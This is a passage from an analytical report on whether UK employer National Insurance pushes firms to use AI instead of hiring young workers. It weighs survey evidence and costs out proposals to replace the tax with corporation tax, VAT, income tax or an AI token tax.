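| Higher employer National Insurance | Low-paid jobs | Hides some of AI's effect |
| Higher minimum wage | Low-paid jobs | Hides some of AI's effect |
| Higher interest rates | Technology, finance and professional services | Can look like AI |
| End of the hiring boom | Technology and other office jobs | Can look like AI |

The April 2025 tax rise fell most heavily on low-paid jobs, whereas jobs exposed to AI tend to pay more. In Anthropic's American data, the most exposed workers earned 47% more on average than those with no exposure. The tax rise and the minimum wage should therefore have reduced hiring more in cafés and shops than in accountancy firms, which would narrow the gap that researchers attribute to AI. The tax rise also came too late to have started the British decline, which was statistically clear by mid-2023,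 more than a year before Reeves announced the increase.

Interest rates are a more serious alternative explanation. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, whose work the government's assessment cites, argued that rising rates explain the American hiring falls better than AI does. Rates began to rise before ChatGPT was released, and information, finance and professional services are both sensitive to borrowing costs and highly exposed to AI. But the gap for young Americans has kept widening long after rates peaked, and it barely shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. No comparable test appears to exist for Britain.

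If technology firms hired too many people in the boom of 2021 and 2022, a comparison that begins in November 2022 starts from an unusually high level, and a return to normal could be mistaken for harm from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that by then exposed occupations in America had already fallen back to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs. The later decline took them below it. Klein Teeselink's data begin in 2021, in the middle of the boom, so his study can't show whether the same was true in Britain.

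British redundancies also suggest that AI isn't the only factor. The research on AI mostly finds weaker hiring without more dismissals, but the British redundancy rate has nearly doubled since the end of 2022, according to Otto in *The government must act now to ensure the AI transition benefits everybody*.

None of these comparisons tests whether the tax gap between workers and AI matters. A British law firm might buy AI instead of hiring a trainee because of National Insurance, or it might have done so anyway, and the lost job would appear in the data as an effect of AI either way. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, well below the British charge on a typical graduate salary, yet there is still a large shortfall of young Americans in exposed jobs. The pattern can evidently appear without a high payroll tax, although such a tax might make it worse.

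### The argument over the tax rise

In October 2026 the skills minister, Jacqui Smith, denied that changes to National Insurance and the minimum wage were the main reason for high youth unemployment. She told Alencar of City AM that the big increase came before Labour took office and that the rate had since been "largely stable". She added that young people "are not paying" National Insurance anyway, and that the extra revenue was helping to shorten hospital waiting lists.

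Her point about timing is mostly right. The youth unemployment rate rose from about 10% in 2022 to 14.6% under the Conservatives and then to 16.4% under Labour, so about 70% of the increase came before Labour took office. But a rate that rose another 1.8 percentage points under Labour wasn't very stable. Interest rates were falling for much of Labour's time in office, and youth unemployment might have fallen too if employing people hadn't become more expensive.

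Her point about exemptions is weaker, because the relief for under-21s doesn't cover most graduates.

The Conservative shadow chancellor, Andrew Griffith, told City AM that there was "a direct connection between the jobs tax and firms laying off staff". Hunt and Grice's *Jobs apocalypse* (2026) used more than 250 media reports to count at least 137,000 actual or planned job losses at large British companies since July 2024. About 45,000 were in retail and hospitality. Around 30% were in finance, law and professional services, including up to 5,000 posts that Barclays expected to cut through greater automation.

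The count can't support Griffith's claim by itself. Newspapers report redundancies much more often than ordinary recruitment, so the count leaves out jobs that the same companies created. It also doesn't separate the effect of the tax from the effects of the minimum wage or weak demand. Nor does it show how many young people lost work, or how many beginners companies never hired.

The best case against the minister comes from the industries where AI matters least. Retail and hospitality lost 140,000 jobs in the year before November 2026, according to Vigar. Many young people get their first job there, and these employers rely heavily on the low-paid staff whose costs rose most in April 2025. In August, Hannah Larsen of the British Chambers of Commerce said firms wanted to hire more young people but rising costs had made it "hugely challenging", Xinhua reported. Nobody has worked out how much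 of the damage the tax caused, but a 19-year-old who can't find bar work and a 23-year-old who can't find a job in accountancy probably face different obstacles. Lower employer National Insurance would make the 23-year-old cheaper to hire, but the 19-year-old is already exempt and would gain only if the pub used its savings on older staff to hire more people.

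## What employers say about AI, tax and hiring

Hiring data can show that a firm took on fewer people, but not why. Employers give their reasons in surveys, but their answers may be unreliable. A firm that opposes a tax may exaggerate the harm the tax does, and a firm that is shrinking because of poor sales may prefer to say AI is the reason.

### How firms say they responded to the tax rise

The most useful survey is the Decision Maker Panel, in which the Bank of England questions about 2,000 chief financial officers a month at firms of all sizes. Soon after Reeves announced the National Insurance increase, the Bank asked firms how they expected to respond, and between August and October 2025 it asked what they had done. Firms could pick several answers. The Bank's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025) compares the expected responses with the actual ones.

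| Response to the tax rise | Expected, November 2024 to January 2025 | Reported, August to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower profit margins | 62% | 64% |
| Higher prices | 56% | 37% |
| Fewer employees | 53% | 44% |
| Lower wages | 38% | 17% |
| Other | 9% | 12% |
| None of these | 3% | 5% |

The wage figures bear most directly on Sunak's argument, because only lower pay narrows the gap in cost between a worker and AI. The Bank asked firms to compare their wages with what they would otherwise have paid, so a smaller pay rise counts as a lower wage, but only 17% reported one. Some of the adjustment in pay may have come later. Panel firms reported annual wage growth of 4.5% in the three months to November 2025 and 3.9% a year later, according to Business Quarter's *UK businesses anticipate persistent pricing pressures* (2026). A weak job market would also slow pay growth, even without the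 tax.

The reports of fewer employees from 44% of firms look like strong evidence that the tax reduced employment. Employment at those firms fell by 4.5% in the year to November 2025, while it grew by 2.1% at the others. The Bank of England concluded that the tax was an important reason for the slowdown in employment, though it may not be the only reason for the difference between the two groups.

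But the firms that blamed the tax were already doing worse. The gap between the groups was 2.9 percentage points in November 2024, five months before employers began paying the higher rate, and it widened to 6.6 points. If the tax caused all of that 3.7-point increase, the loss would be about 1.6% of all jobs at the firms the panel represents (0.44 × 3.7, because the panel's results are weighted by employment), or several hundred thousand jobs across the private sector. The Resolution Foundation had forecast a loss of 85,000 from the tax and the minimum wage together. More likely, firms that shrank for various reasons were more inclined to tick "fewer employees" when the Bank asked about the tax.

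Employers also describe tax rises and tax cuts very differently. Most firms claiming the relief for under-21s told HMRC that it hadn't changed whom they hired. Employers could be honest about both, because the relief covers few workers and many firms didn't know they were getting it. The difference could also arise because employers complain about a tax more readily than they credit a relief.

### Plans to hire less

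The share of panel firms that had reduced staff was nine percentage points lower than the share that had expected to. This gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys that record only plans, such as those by CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff. The law firm Lewis Silkin cites a CIPD survey from early 2025 in which a third of respondents intended to reduce hiring or make redundancies because of rising employment costs. Lewis Silkin favours cutting the tax, but it warned that some employers may have exaggerated the effect of changes they opposed.

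"Employment costs" also covers more than National Insurance. Lewis Silkin's *CIPD Labour Market Outlook* (2025), a summary of the next quarter's survey, lists the tax and the minimum wage together as reasons employers were recruiting less and limiting training. The Decision Maker Panel survey covered the two separately, and 29% of firms said they had lowered employment because of the minimum wage, compared with 44% for the tax.

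A firm can hire less than it had intended and still end the year with more staff, so the CIPD figure does not mean that a third of employers planned to shrink. Workplace Journal's *Employer confidence hits decade-low as redundancies rise and recruitment slows* reports that 16% of employers expected to cut jobs over the following three months, up from 11%.

Employers also name other causes when a survey lists them. In CIPD's *Labour Market Outlook Winter 2025/26*, about two in five expected to hire fewer permanent workers because of the Employment Rights Act, which strengthens workers' legal protections. That is close to the share of panel firms that blamed National Insurance. The same firm can give both answers, so adding the percentages would count some of the lost jobs twice.

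Hiring plans have stayed weak in 2026. CIPD measures them as the share of employers expecting to add staff over the next three months minus the share expecting to cut staff. This balance fell from +21 in autumn 2024 to +8 the following spring, and was still only +9 in CIPD's *Labour Market Outlook Summer 2026* (2026), when private employers' recruitment plans were at a record low. In the spring survey, which Learning News reported, 58% of employers called managing costs their top priority.

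The Decision Maker Panel has also recorded falling employment for a second year. In April, firms expected no change in staff numbers over the following 12 months, according to the Bank of England's *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data* (2026). But in the three months to November, employment was 0.6% lower than a year earlier, Business Quarter reported. The tax rise took effect before that year began, so it can explain the latest fall only if firms were slow to respond. By then, firms had new reasons to cut costs, including a jump in energy prices and a rise in the Bank's interest rate to 4% in November.

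### What firms say AI is doing to jobs

The survey City AM cited alongside Sunak's column comes from the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body. City AM attributed the 41% figure for AI-enabled job cuts to "businesses", without saying where they were or when they were surveyed. According to BSI's *Flourishing in the AI Workforce* (2025), the polling company FocalData questioned just over 850 business leaders in Australia, China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the United States. The survey ran from 14 to 25 August 2025, seven months before Sunak's column.

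BSI's announcement gives no separate figures for Britain. If the sample was divided evenly, about 120 of the leaders were British, and a result of 41% from that group would have a margin of error of around nine points. The announcement also paraphrases the questions, which makes the loosely worded answers hard to interpret. A leader might agree that AI is "enabling" cuts even if the firm hasn't made any. And the 31% whose organisations explore AI before considering a human hire may still find it inadequate and recruit somebody.

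BSI's result on entry-level roles fits Sunak's concern about young people better. In it, 39% of leaders said their organisations had already reduced or cut these roles because AI was doing research, administrative and briefing work. Half of large firms had cut junior roles, compared with 30% of small and medium-sized ones.

Bigger surveys find much less effect on jobs. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, several of whom work at the three institutions that run the Decision Maker Panel, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia. While 69% of firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment at their own firm over the previous three years. *Generative AI: degenerative for jobs?* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, also reports little effect on jobs at the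 panel's firms. It cites an Office for National Statistics survey in which only 4% of firms using AI had reduced their headcount.

BSI's poll came first, so the passage of time can't explain the contrast. The different questions probably explain part of it. A firm that replaces two trainees with software and hires two experienced engineers has cut entry-level roles, but its total employment hasn't changed. An executive also may not count a graduate the firm never recruited as a job lost to AI. The Yotzov result is therefore good evidence that AI had not caused large overall job losses by early 2026, but weaker evidence about openings for beginners.

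The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%. The fall in employment that executives predicted over three years is barely larger than the fall from all causes that the Decision Maker Panel recorded in the year to November 2026.

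Surveys give very different estimates of how many British firms expect AI to reduce headcount. In CIPD's *Labour Market Outlook Autumn 2025* (2025), 76% of employers allowed staff to use AI and 17% expected this to reduce headcount, with clerical and junior roles among the most vulnerable. CIPD surveyed 2,019 senior HR professionals and other decision-makers, and weighted the results to represent employers of every size. A year later, the accountancy and consulting firm Deloitte found that 52% of chief financial officers expected AI to reduce headcount, according to The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026).

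The apparent tripling of expectations in a year may partly reflect who was surveyed. Deloitte's survey covers large businesses, which BSI found were cutting junior jobs faster than small ones, and finance directors may describe as a saving what a human resources manager would call a reorganisation. Some of the increase is probably real, because AI has become much more capable since 2025. Only a third of the finance chiefs expected higher profit margins in the next year, which is awkward for Sunak's plan to raise more money from profits.

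Other firms say AI is adding jobs. TechRadar's *Everyone said AI would kill jobs* reports an August 2026 survey in which 54% of British businesses said AI had created new roles. AI can create some jobs and remove others at the same company, so a survey that covers only one of these effects will be one-sided.

Executives also have reasons to misstate AI's effect on jobs. Some may tell investors that software has made 200 posts unnecessary because that sounds better than admitting that orders are down or that the firm hired too many people in 2021. Others may play AI down to avoid alarming staff. Anonymous surveys reduce both incentives but don't remove them, because managers can believe their own explanations.

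### Whether the tax led firms to choose AI

Sunak's central claim is that National Insurance leads firms to use AI instead of hiring people, but none of the surveys cited here asks firms whether it has done so.

The Decision Maker Panel has the closest evidence on tax, but automation wasn't on its list of possible responses to the tax rise. A law firm that bought an AI system instead of recruiting a paralegal because of the tax rise would have ticked "fewer employees", as would a pub that cut its bar staff. Some firms may have meant automation when they chose "other", but at most 12% chose that option. BSI asked whether firms look at AI before hiring, but its announcement gives no sign that it asked why. In a Lewis Silkin survey, about one in four UK-based employers named taxation and employer contributions as their main regulatory challenge in workforce planning, but that finding doesn't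 cover AI.

City AM's article put the BSI figures a few paragraphs above a remark that employers had factored higher employment costs into decisions to slow recruitment. The figures came from different employers answering different questions, so they can't establish that higher costs were driving firms towards AI, though a reader could draw that conclusion from the article.

In September 2025 the clothing retailer Next told investors that its vacancies had fallen by 35% over two years, with deeper falls in its shops, according to the live blog *Rolling coverage of the latest economic and financial news* (2025). Next blamed the minimum wage and employer National Insurance, as well as mechanisation, AI and employment law. It presented tax and AI as separate pressures, whereas Sunak argues that the tax strengthens the incentive to automate.

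Reports from the Bank of England's Agents, regional staff who interview businesses throughout the year, offer indirect support for that link. In the *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2025) for December, more firms said they weren't replacing people who left and were looking for efficiency gains instead. Many also had squeezed profit margins. Firms under cost pressure were evidently trying to do the same work with fewer people, which they could do by using AI but also by rearranging shifts. National Insurance was only one of the costs they faced.

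A better survey would ask about a particular post the firm had decided not to fill. It would ask whether AI now does the work, what the system costs, and whether the firm would have hired someone if it had owed no National Insurance on the worker. The answers would still depend on managers knowing how much tax the firm pays.

### "Flat is the new up"

Sunak's own evidence about employers' motives comes from what chief executives have told him in private, including the phrase "flat is the new up". HR Grapevine's *Ex-PM Rishi Sunak warns AI is 'flattening' entry-level jobs market* reports him saying that company bosses told him the rapid deployment of AI tools was affecting their hiring of young workers.

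Sunak didn't say how many chief executives he meant or which industries they work in. They are unlikely to be typical, because a former prime minister with his advisory roles will mostly meet the heads of large companies, many of them keen on AI. They may admit to him in private what they wouldn't tell their own staff, but nobody else can check what they said or how he put the question.

The Bank of England publishes summaries of its Agents' interviews, which cover many more firms, so they offer a partial check. In July 2026 the Bank's *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2026) described employment intentions as "broadly flat". Salvador (2026) reports in *UK firms report patchy recovery while hiring plans stay flat* that the next summary found little appetite to expand workforces, even though conditions were improving in parts of services and manufacturing.

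Those reports confirm that hiring was flat, but they offer less support for the claim that firms were growing at the same time. In July the Agents' contacts reported subdued growth, and a firm whose sales are barely rising has little reason to recruit whether or not it uses AI. The improvement later in the summer is closer to what Sunak described, but it was patchy.

CIPD's spring survey fits Sunak's account less well. In two of the sectors most exposed to AI, far more employers planned to add staff than to cut them. Professional services, which includes law and accountancy, had the strongest employment balance of any industry at +25, followed by IT at +20. These employers may have been looking for experienced people, in which case graduates would still struggle to get hired.

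The chief executives' remarks, as Sunak reported them, concern AI and hiring. He supplied the link to National Insurance himself.

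## Proposals to replace, cut or match the tax

Sunak would raise corporation tax to replace employer National Insurance, which brings in about a third more than corporation tax does now. On a simple count, companies would have to pay well over twice as much corporation tax as they do today. Several offsetting effects would make the increase smaller, but it would still be one of the largest tax changes in modern British history.

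### How much the employer's contribution raises

Published figures for employer National Insurance receipts range from £108bn to £143.9bn a year. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget, forecasts £214.2bn from all National Insurance in 2026–27. Its main receipts table doesn't separate employers' contributions from those of employees and the self-employed, but the tax rules can be used to narrow the range.

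Employers pay at least 69% of the combined employer and employee National Insurance for an ordinary employee over 21. Their share is 73% on a salary of £30,000 and is lowest at £50,270, where the employee's rate drops to 2%. Contributions from the self-employed, the exemption for under-21s and the Employment Allowance all reduce employers' share of the national total. If that share is between two thirds and 70%, employers pay £143bn to £150bn.

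The £108bn figure is only half of the total, a smaller share than today's rates would produce, so it probably predates the tax rise of April 2025. Adding the £25bn from that rise gives £133bn. Wages have also grown since, so the calculations below use £145bn.

### The profits tax that would replace it

The OBR expects corporation tax from companies outside the North Sea oil and gas industry to raise £107.2bn in 2026–27. At the main rate of 25%, that implies about £429bn of taxable profits, although some small companies pay a lower rate. Each extra percentage point would raise about £4.3bn if companies did not change their behaviour. Raising another £145bn would therefore require an increase of nearly 34 points, to about 59%.

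Some of the £145bn is money the government pays to itself. The NHS and state schools pay employer National Insurance from tax-funded budgets. If the government abolished the charge, it could cut those budgets by the same amount without reducing what they can buy. Assuming public employers pay a fifth of the total, roughly their share of the workforce, the government would need to replace £116bn, and the rate would be 52%.

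Private employers also deduct National Insurance from their taxable profits. If the charge disappeared while wages and prices stayed the same, profits would rise by £116bn and the government would tax the increase. The rate *t* that leaves revenue unchanged is then the solution to

*t* × (429 + 116) = 107 + 116

with the amounts in billions of pounds. It comes to about 41%.

| Calculation | Revenue to replace | Corporation tax rate |
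|---|---|---|
| Whole employer contribution | £145bn | 59% |
| Without public employers | £116bn | 52% |
| Also counting the rise in taxable profits | £116bn | 41% |

Even 41% would be enough only if every private employer were a profitable company. Charities pay no corporation tax on most of their income. Many large law and accountancy firms are partnerships, whose partners pay income tax on the profits instead. If only half of the £116bn became taxable company profit, the rate would have to be about 46%, before counting any tax on the other half. The partnerships would also keep their National Insurance saving without paying the higher corporation tax, unless the government raised taxes on partners too. Law and accountancy, two of the three fields Sunak named on Newsnight, would therefore gain more than most from the swap.

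Over time, firms would pass on some of the saving as higher pay, on which the government would collect income tax and employee National Insurance. In Parallel Parliament's *National Insurance Contributions (Secondary Class 1 Contributions) Bill Debate* (2025), a Conservative peer cites an IFS estimate that the 2025 rise would soon raise only £16bn a year, not £25bn, partly because of how firms adjusted. If abolition worked the same way in reverse, the government would recover about 36% of its cost through other taxes. The necessary rate would then be in the low 40s, even if little of the saving stayed in profits.

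Companies would also react to the higher rate. Healey's October Budget raised an extra tax on bank profits from 3% to 6% for 15 months. The OBR expects this to raise £1.5bn, after losing £190m, about a tenth of the potential yield, because some banks will move profits out of the UK. A permanent increase of 16 points or more would give every multinational a much stronger reason to report its profits elsewhere. Britain last had a main rate above 40% in the mid-1980s, when moving profits between countries was harder.

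Profits are also harder to forecast than wages. Between March and October 2026, the OBR revised its forecast for this year's onshore corporation tax by nearly 6%, mostly because financial companies had done better than expected. It revised its forecast for National Insurance by just over 1%. A government that funded pensions and the health service from taxes on profits would have to borrow more in bad years or keep a larger reserve.

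Sunak spoke of making the change "over time", and small steps would require much smaller tax rises. Cutting the employer rate from 15% to 14% would cost £9.7bn before any offsets, which a corporation tax rate of about 26.3% would cover on the same assumptions as the 41% figure. A government could take a few such steps and see how employers and companies responded. If Sunak meant to abolish the employee's contribution too, the simple calculation gives a corporation tax rate of 75%, which isn't a serious option.

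The case for abolishing employer national insurance also rests on problems unrelated to AI. Tax Policy Associates' *How to reform employer national insurance* (2024) argued for abolition before the last rise, on the grounds that a firm owes the tax only when it employs someone. This encourages avoidance and leads to disputes over who counts as an employee. Abolition would remove the tax incentive to present workers as freelancers or replace them with software. But firms would have to pay for the change through their profits, even if they had never done either.

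### Whether AI will raise taxable profits in Britain

On the cost of abolishing the tax, Sunak argues that AI will make companies more productive and so give the government more profit to tax. To cover the cost at the present 25% rate, profits would have to rise by about £350bn, or roughly four fifths, on top of the increase from abolition itself.

The official productivity estimates don't support a rise that large. In July, the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) repeated its central estimate that AI would add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. That would make the economy about 2% larger, which is worth £64bn at its present size. If all of that became taxable profit in Britain, corporation tax would rise by £16bn. In the OBR's most optimistic scenario, AI adds 0.8 points a year, and the same calculation gives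 £66bn, which is still less than the £87bn needed to cover the cost.

The estimates date from November 2025, and AI has advanced so much since then that the gain may well be larger. But nobody knows how much of it would go to profits. Labour's share of national income in Britain has stayed near 55% since the mid-1980s, even as computers and the internet spread. AI could lower that share by taking over tasks, or raise it by creating new work for people. The OBR thinks AI could replace the work of about 10% of British workers within ten years, and could help another 30% with theirs.

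Profits could also grow at the expense of wages, and that would cost the government money under the current system. The OBR tested an extreme case in which wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP to 20% by 2075 while GDP stays the same. It assumed an average tax rate of 46% on wages and 27% on profits. Moving 20% of GDP from wages to profits therefore loses

20 × (0.46 − 0.27) = 3.8

per cent of GDP in tax. This is the best official support for Sunak's warning about public revenue. The scale of the fall is at the upper end of what economists have considered, and the OBR notes that the tax rates could change, for example if future governments responded with new policies.

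The OBR's medium-term forecast shows no such change. It expects onshore corporation tax to grow from 3.4% of GDP this year to 3.6% in 2031–32, and National Insurance from 6.7% to 6.8%. Repeating the simplest calculation for 2031–32 gives a replacement rate of 57% instead of 59%, so waiting five years would barely make the swap easier.

### Where the profit from AI ends up

Suppose a law firm run as a company replaces a worker on £30,000 with an AI system from an American supplier that pays no British tax. If the worker doesn't find another job, the government loses £8,630 in income tax and employee and employer National Insurance. It gains corporation tax on whatever the firm saves, so the net effect on revenue depends heavily on the price of the AI.

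| Price of the AI | Change in revenue under today's taxes | Change in revenue after Sunak's swap |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | −£7,690 | −£4,880 |
| £5,000 | −£1,440 | +£5,370 |

The last column assumes no employer National Insurance and a corporation tax rate of 41%. If the AI costs £30,000, nearly all the money that used to pay the worker goes abroad, where British corporation tax doesn't apply to it. If it costs £5,000, the law firm keeps most of the money as profit. With these tax rates, the government would gain revenue whenever the AI cost less than about £18,100. Under today's taxes, it would lose a little revenue even if the AI were free.

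I think the strongest fiscal argument for Sunak's plan is that a tax system that relied more on profits would lose less revenue if cheap AI replaced a lot of workers. This would hold even if the AI came from abroad, because British customers would make most of the gain. The plan would work badly if a few foreign suppliers could charge almost as much for AI as the workers had cost.

If rival law firms buy the same cheap AI, competition will probably push them to cut their fees, passing the gain to their clients. The government can collect corporation tax on that gain if the clients are profitable British companies. If the clients are people buying a house or making a will, they will have more money to spend, which the government can tax through VAT but not corporation tax.

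The OBR lists AI profits going overseas as a risk to public revenue, along with higher unemployment, the cost of retraining, and losing investment to other countries. It also warns that existing taxes may not capture AI profits efficiently. Britain's existing digital services tax was designed for foreign technology companies that make little taxable profit in the country. It charges 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media sites and online marketplaces earn from British users. The OBR expects it to raise £1.1bn this year, less than 1% of what employer National Insurance brings in.

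### Denmark, New Zealand and the other replacements

The two countries City AM held up as examples don't rely on high profits taxes either. Denmark's corporation tax rate is 22%, below Britain's, and New Zealand's is 28%, above it. Denmark pays for its welfare state mainly through income tax, including an 8% contribution that workers pay on almost all their earnings, and also charges 25% VAT. New Zealand has a lower overall tax burden and gets an unusually large share of its revenue from a 15% consumption tax on nearly everything people buy, including food.

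Britain could follow either example more easily than it could double corporation tax, because income tax and VAT both already raise more. These figures show how much each tax would have to grow to bring in £116bn if no one changed their behaviour in response.

| Tax | Forecast for 2026–27 | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | £365.4bn | 32% |
| VAT | £186.4bn | 62% |
| Onshore corporation tax | £107.2bn | 108% |

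The Danish approach might do little to narrow the gap between workers and AI in the long run. At first, the worker on £30,000 would cost a law firm £3,750 less. But the worker's take-home pay would fall, workers would press for higher wages to make up for it, and the gap would reopen as wages rose. Higher income tax also discourages some work. The OBR estimates that freezing income tax and National Insurance thresholds between 2022 and 2031 could reduce the supply of labour by the equivalent of 215,000 people working average hours. Income tax does have a clear advantage over National Insurance, which is that it doesn't fall only on income from work.

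Moving towards New Zealand's system would spread the cost to everyone who spends money, including pensioners and people living on wealth. If Britain kept its present exemptions, the standard rate of VAT would have to rise from 20% to about 32%. Taxing food and children's clothes, as New Zealand does, would allow a lower rate but would hit poor families hardest unless the government raised their benefits. Higher VAT also raises prices, and the state pension goes up at least as fast as prices, so the government would have to spend some of the extra revenue on pensions.

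The law firm's VAT is the same whether a person or an AI system does the work, so this swap would close the gap without creating another. An insurer that can't reclaim VAT already pays more tax on AI than on a worker at the same price, and the swap would widen that gap. With VAT at 32% and no National Insurance, the insurer would pay about £9,700 in tax on a £30,000 AI system and none on the worker. Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes if AI displaces labour, but they would avoid this problem by not taxing AI that firms use in production.

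### Taxing AI instead

A government could also narrow the gap by taxing AI. In June, when Keir Starmer was about to leave office, James Reed, who runs the recruitment company Reed, urged the next prime minister to tax technology rather than people and to reverse the £25bn National Insurance rise (Reed, 2026, *Tax the robots to fix our jobs crisis*). His company earns money when employers hire, so he has an interest in cheaper hiring, just as AI companies have an interest in avoiding a levy.

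Reed would pay for the reversal by reforming welfare and ending the triple lock, which raises the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5%. Those savings would come slowly. The government has since announced a less generous version of the triple lock from April 2030, which the OBR expects to save nothing by 2031–32, though it could save a great deal over 50 years.

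The hard part of any AI tax is deciding what to charge. One option is a percentage of what firms spend on AI. A 12.5% rate would match the National Insurance on a £30,000 salary if the AI also cost £30,000. If the AI cost £5,000, the tax would be only £625, and the firm would still save tens of thousands of pounds by replacing the worker. To raise £145bn at that rate, British firms would have to spend nearly £1.2 trillion a year on AI, more than a third of GDP. The tax could discourage some automation or raise a little extra revenue, but it could not replace National Insurance in the foreseeable future.

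The think-tank plan that The National reported in August would tax tokens, or chunks of text, instead. AI companies already count tokens to bill business customers, so the tax looks easy to collect. Suppliers could add it to the bill, as electricity companies do with VAT, and foreign suppliers could register with HMRC as they do for other taxes.

But tokens are a poor measure of work. If a system that replaces a paralegal processes a billion tokens a year, a tax of £3.75 per million tokens would match the £3,750 of National Insurance. If a system that replaces a programmer on the same salary processes ten billion tokens, as it might because it repeatedly rereads a large body of code, the tax would be £37,500. Different models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and some produce long chains of reasoning before a short answer. A supplier could reduce its customers' tax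 by designing a model that packs more text into each token, without changing what the model does.

A fixed charge per token would also add a larger percentage to the price of AI as AI got cheaper. A £1 tax on a million tokens adds 10% to a price of £10 and doubles a price of £1. Supporters might welcome that, since cheap AI is most likely to replace people. But the charge would apply equally to a tool that helps a nurse write up notes or a trainee check a contract, because HMRC can't tell from a token count whether the software replaced anyone.

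Large firms could easily avoid a tax on AI tokens. A company could download a freely available model and run it on its own servers, where no supplier counts the tokens. The government could require the company to count them itself, but inspectors would have to check its computer logs. A multinational could have its Irish or Indian office run the AI and send the finished work to London. Small businesses that pay for ordinary subscriptions would have fewer ways to avoid the tax.

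Economists also object, more basically, that taxing what firms use in production wastes output. Even in models that support a robot tax, the best rate is mostly about 5% or less, and the reasons for it have little to do with replacing payroll taxes. Ministers could more easily raise revenue from AI by taxing the profits and spending it creates, and they could encourage hiring by cutting the tax on it.

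In November, Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors' *AI Tax* (2026) said the Treasury was "reportedly" examining such a tax while it assessed how automation, job losses and moving profits could affect revenue. The law firm was repeating someone else's report. The OBR's warning in July gave the Treasury good reason to study the question, but studying a tax does not mean the Treasury is close to proposing one. City AM had reported in March that ministers rejected a levy on firms that replace workers with AI. The Treasury may be looking at the idea again under a new chancellor.

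### The CBI and under-25s proposals

Most of the proposals ministers have received are much smaller than Sunak's. The CBI wants employers to start paying the tax on earnings above £6,000 instead of £5,000. This would save employers £150 a year for each worker earning more than £6,000, unless the employer is already exempt. If it covered about 27 million employees, it would cost roughly £4bn a year before accounting for how firms respond. If it created the 41,000 jobs the CBI claims, the cost would be nearly £100,000 per job.

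The claim is believable. A £150 saving cuts the cost of employing someone on a £30,000 salary by 0.44%. When Hungary cut contributions for older workers, each 1% cut in labour costs produced about 0.3% more jobs. Applying that result to 27 million people gives about 36,000 jobs. But the Hungarian cut covered only one age group, and workers may receive more of the saving as higher pay when a cut covers everyone.

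Raising the threshold at least directs help to where the last tax rise did most damage. It would save 1.5% of the cost of employing a part-time worker on £9,100. The OBR says employment has fallen more sharply in lower-paid industries since April 2025, as it expected from a lower threshold combined with a rising minimum wage, but it considers it too early to judge the total effect. HMRC is due to publish a full evaluation in 2027.

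A £150 difference would hardly affect the law firm's choice between a paralegal and an AI system. The firm would prefer the AI at any price below £33,600, compared with £33,750 today.

MPs have called for scrapping employer National Insurance for everyone under 25, arguing that the 15% charge was pricing young people out of jobs at small and medium-sized firms (Ingham, *MPs*, July 2026). This would extend the existing exemption for under-21s to most new graduates. For a 22-year-old on £30,000, it would remove the whole £3,750 gap Sunak described, at a small fraction of the cost of his plan. If two million people aged 21 to 24 earned an average of £24,000, it would cost about £5.7bn a year before firms reacted.

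The exemption would create a new jump in employers' costs when a worker turns 25. Keeping someone hired at 22 would cost 12.5% more three years later, making them more expensive relative to AI. By then the worker should have useful experience, which would make software less likely to replace them. Most of the money would also go to employers for people they would have employed anyway, as HMRC's survey suggests already happens with the relief for under-21s.

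### The October 2026 Budget

Healey adopted neither proposal in his first Budget on 28 October. The OBR's account of the tax measures lists no change to employer National Insurance or the main rate of corporation tax, and employers still start paying National Insurance at £5,000. The Budget therefore did not change the comparison between a worker and an AI subscription.

HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) says the government rejected "broad-based tax rises" because the conflict in the Middle East had put families and businesses under pressure. Healey used some of his margin against the fiscal rules to cover higher interest on government debt. The main rule requires revenue to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30, and he expects to meet it with £15bn to spare. Exempting under-25s would use more than a third of that margin, and the CBI's threshold would use more than a quarter. Abolishing employer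 National Insurance without a replacement would cost nearly ten times the margin.

Several measures did affect how Britain taxes capital, which is relevant to Sunak's wider argument. Healey's changes to tax write-offs for equipment should together raise about £1bn a year. He increased tax rates on savings and property income by another two percentage points from April 2027. He also tightened rules that let company owners pay capital gains tax instead of higher rates on dividends, but gave founders of some fast-growing companies a new 10% capital gains rate.

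These changes move in Sunak's direction by taxing income from capital somewhat more heavily. But the government is using the money to fund other policies and reduce borrowing, and none of it to cut the tax on jobs. The OBR expects total taxes to pass their previous record share of GDP in 2027–28 and reach 38.6% by 2031–32. A chancellor who began Sunak's swap would be raising taxes on profits on top of these increases.

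### The Milburn review

The most detailed official proposal came three weeks later from Alan Milburn, a former Labour health secretary. The government had asked him to investigate why nearly a million young people are not in education, employment or training. His review, *From a Welfare State to a Working State* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), covers schools, health and benefits as well as jobs. Milburn wrote in the foreword that the government had "no neat lever" to pull.

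Milburn recommends raising the National Insurance threshold for employees aged 21 to 24 from £5,000 to £10,000. *What the Milburn review could mean for hospitality* (Lutrario, 2026) reports that the increase would be phased in over five years, starting with hospitality and retail, and would depend on the public finances. Those two industries provide 37% of the jobs held by people aged 16 to 24.

Once complete, the change would save an employer up to £750 a year per worker. The saving would be largest, as a share of costs, for part-time and low-paid jobs.

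| Worker aged 21 to 24 | Employer's cost now | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time on £12,000 | £13,050 | 5.7% |
| Full-time on the minimum wage | about £27,800 | 2.7% |
| On £30,000 | £33,750 | 2.2% |

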